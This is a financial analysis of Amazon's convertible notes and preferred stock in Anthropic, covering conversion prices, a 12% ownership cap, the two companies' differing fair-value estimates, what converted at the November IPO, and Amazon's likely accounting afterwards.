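*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus, reports that Amazon's notes had $6.2 billion of principal and could convert into 1,840,444,962 shares. That is about $3.37 a share. The principal is slightly more than the $5.9 billion cost implied by Amazon's March balances.

The shares are Class N common stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N as identical to the Class A stock the company sold to the public, except that Class N has no vote and generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

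The $3.37 is an average. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives two conversion prices, about $2.09 and $5.05, depending on the year of the note. Only one split of the $6.2 billion produces 1.84 billion shares at those prices, in billions:

2.2 ÷ 2.09 + 4.0 ÷ 5.05 ≈ 1.84

The $4.0 billion matches what Amazon invested under its second agreement, of late 2024. If the two are the same money, none of it had converted before the offering, and all the earlier conversions came from the first $4.0 billion. It would also mean that the notes Amazon bought in 2025 had a conversion price set in 2024, when Anthropic was worth far less.

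Anthropic filed the underlying contracts with its prospectus but blacked out several conversion prices and the amounts of computing capacity that unlock Amazon's further financing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### The 12% cap and partial conversion

Amazon had disclosed that its notes were subject to an ownership cap, and Anthropic's prospectus put the cap at 12%. The cap applies to "partially diluted" stock, as 董 translates the term in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, a Chinese news report on the October filing. That count includes some shares not yet issued. Amazon may waive the cap. If it doesn't, any portion of the notes that can't convert stays as debt and may convert in later quarters.

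To see why this leads to conversion in portions, suppose a company has 1,000 shares, an investor owns 100 of them, and the investor's notes could convert into 200 more.

1. The investor converts until it holds 12%. That takes about 23 new shares, which bring it to 123 out of 1,023.
2. The notes for the other 177 shares stay outstanding.
3. The company sells 500 shares to other people. The investor's 123 shares are now only about 8% of the total.
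4. There is room again, and the investor can convert notes for about 68 more shares.

A funding round dilutes an investor's stake, which makes room for a conversion. Amazon converted notes in the first and third quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic raised money in each of those quarters.

No notes converted in the second quarter of 2026, although Anthropic raised $65 billion. The reason may be that Amazon bought $10 billion of preferred stock that quarter. At $58.90 a share, the round created about 1.1 billion shares, which would raise a 12% cap by about 132 million shares. Amazon's $10 billion bought at least 170 million shares, and more if it paid a lower price for some of them. If purchased stock counts toward the cap, the purchase used up the entire increase and left none for the notes.

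No source confirms that the cap governed the 2025 conversions. Amazon has not explained them, and the direct evidence concerns the offering and the period after it. The cap fits the timing well and is consistent with only the older notes seeming to have converted, but so is a rule under which a funding round converted only certain notes. The cap is the more likely explanation because it was in the notes and would have produced this pattern.

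### The notes on Anthropic's books

The convertible notes Amazon holds are a liability in Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic carries them at fair value and, unlike Amazon, records changes in that value in profit or loss. Because the notes convert into a fixed number of shares, each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.84 billion to both the liability and the company's pre-tax loss, with no cash outflow.

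Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was a non-cash charge for changes in the fair value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity, in which an investor pays now for shares to be issued later), according to 董. Without the charge, the loss would have been about $8.3 billion. Most of the charge must have come from Amazon's notes, which rose in value by about $57 billion over the same six months, by Amazon's estimates.

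The same rise in value therefore produced a huge loss in Anthropic's net income and a huge gain in Amazon's AOCI. Someone comparing the two companies' profits would see the loss but not the gain.

### Two valuations of the same notes

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that the two companies valued the notes differently on 30 September 2026, Amazon at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion. Both figures cover the same notes, since Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding. Per share, Amazon's figure is about $79.44 and Anthropic's about $70.91.

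Cape Fear Advisors considers some gap normal, because the holder and the issuer value the notes from different positions and the fair value of a liability reflects the risk that the issuer won't pay. But the firm calls the size of this gap unexplained.

Credit risk is unlikely to explain the $15.7 billion gap. The notes' principal was only $6.2 billion, and nearly all their value came from the right to receive shares. Different assumptions about the listing, such as its date, its price and the discount for lack of marketability, could more easily explain it. A difference of about ten percentage points in that discount would be enough.

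Changes in the estimates also suggest that the companies disagreed about when the notes gained value. Anthropic's charge for the first nine months was $94.3 billion, which leaves about $21.9 billion for the third quarter. Amazon raised its valuation by $48.3 billion in that quarter. If nearly all of Anthropic's charges came from the notes, Anthropic valued them at about $109 billion in June, when Amazon valued them at $97.9 billion. Anthropic's estimate would then have been higher than Amazon's in June but lower in September, which is hard to explain by a fixed difference in method.

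The offering price allows a rough test. At $83, the full 1.84 billion shares come to about $152.8 billion:

| Valuation of the notes | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 September | $130.5 billion | $70.91 |
| Middle of the $70 to $78 offering range | $136.2 billion | $74.00 |
| Amazon, 30 September | $146.2 billion | $79.44 |
| Offering price, 18 November | $152.8 billion | $83.00 |

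Amazon's estimate was about 4% too low on this test and Anthropic's about 15%. That doesn't prove Amazon had the better estimate in September, because investor demand may have changed in the seven weeks before the pricing. The test also treats a note as if it were already stock, although Amazon could not convert most of its notes at once.

The lack of voting rights seems to matter less. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, bought $26.0 billion of nonvoting Class N stock alongside the offering at the same $83 a share the public paid. They may have had business reasons to accept that price, but their purchases give little support for discounting Amazon's shares because they are nonvoting.

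### What converted at the offering

Amazon chose not to waive the cap, and only about 16% of the notes converted at the offering, into 292,768,653 shares. The rest became what Anthropic calls rollover notes, which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays any remaining notes in cash at maturity. Repayment would be a very poor outcome for Amazon if the share price were near the offering price, but Amazon should be able to convert before maturity by waiving the cap.

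The rollover notes convert at the lowest of the original conversion price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. Amazon would therefore get more shares if the stock fell below the original conversion price. That price averages $3.37, so the stock would have to fall about 96%.

Amazon's preferred stock also became Class N stock at the offering. Together with the converted notes, this gave Amazon 1,936,452,353 shares. In the table, the shares from preferred stock are that total minus the shares from notes, and all values use a price of $83 per share.

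| | Class N shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From preferred stock | about 1.64 billion | $136.4 billion |
| From notes converted at the offering | 0.29 billion | $24.3 billion |
| **Held after the offering** | **1.94 billion** | **$160.7 billion** |
| Still in rollover notes | 1.55 billion | $128.5 billion |
| **Held if all notes converted** | **3.48 billion** | **$289.2 billion** |

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also uses the final prospectus and reports the same holding of 14.6%, or 23.6% if all the notes converted. A day or two earlier, Technopolis News had slightly different figures of 14.7% and 23.8%, and *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) counted 1.92 billion shares. The totals changed because Anthropic enlarged the offering when it set the price.

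Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's 13.2 billion outstanding shares. This is compatible with the 12% cap because the cap uses a larger, partially diluted share count. If the cap covers all of Amazon's stock and Amazon converted as much as the cap allowed, that count was about 16.1 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors' widest count is 18.1 billion shares, including employee stock options and the rollover notes. On that count, Amazon's current holding is 10.7% and its full claim is 19.2%. INDmoney's estimate of 19.7% is close to the full claim largely because two effects happened to offset each other. In June, Amazon carried its notes and preferred stock at less than the $58.90 a share behind Anthropic's valuation, which lowered the estimate. The valuation was also based on fewer shares than the November count, which raised it.

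### Amazon's accounting once Anthropic has a share price

Amazon adjusted its preferred stock by only $39 million in the third quarter of 2026 because there was no newer funding round. It still carried the stock at about $56.40 a share, while valuing the notes at more than $79. This difference should end with the fourth quarter. Class N stock is not listed, but it converts into listed Class A stock when sold, so Amazon will most likely revalue its shares at the market price every quarter and book gains and losses in "Other income (expense), net", as it does with Rivian.

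The first effect would be another gain, of about $67 billion before tax if Anthropic's shares ended December at $83. At that price, the stock converted from preferred would be worth about $43.9 billion more than its September carrying value. The notes that converted at the offering would add roughly $23 billion, nearly all of it moved from accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI). The actual gain depends on the year-end share price and the value of the notes on the day they converted.

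After that, Amazon's profit can fall as well as rise with Anthropic's share price. A 10% move from $83 changes the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic by about $16 billion, more than half of Amazon's operating income in the third quarter of 2026.

The equity method didn't apply partly because Amazon held preferred stock. Class N is common stock, so Amazon will have to judge whether it has significant influence over Anthropic. If it decides it does, accounting rules would still let it choose fair value over the equity method.

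The rollover notes are still debt. If they remain classified as available-for-sale, Amazon will include their gain, about $123 billion before tax at $83 a share, in profit only as they convert. Outsiders will be able to check Amazon's estimates more easily because they now have both the share count and a daily price.

A listing could also change that treatment, because the rule on splitting a conversion right from its loan may apply once Anthropic's shares are easy to sell. Amazon will have to judge whether 1.55 billion shares subject to an ownership cap count as easy to sell. Its 10-K for 2026, due in early 2027, should contain the first audited accounts that require this decision. Until more of the notes convert, each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price still adds about $1.55 billion to Anthropic's loss.
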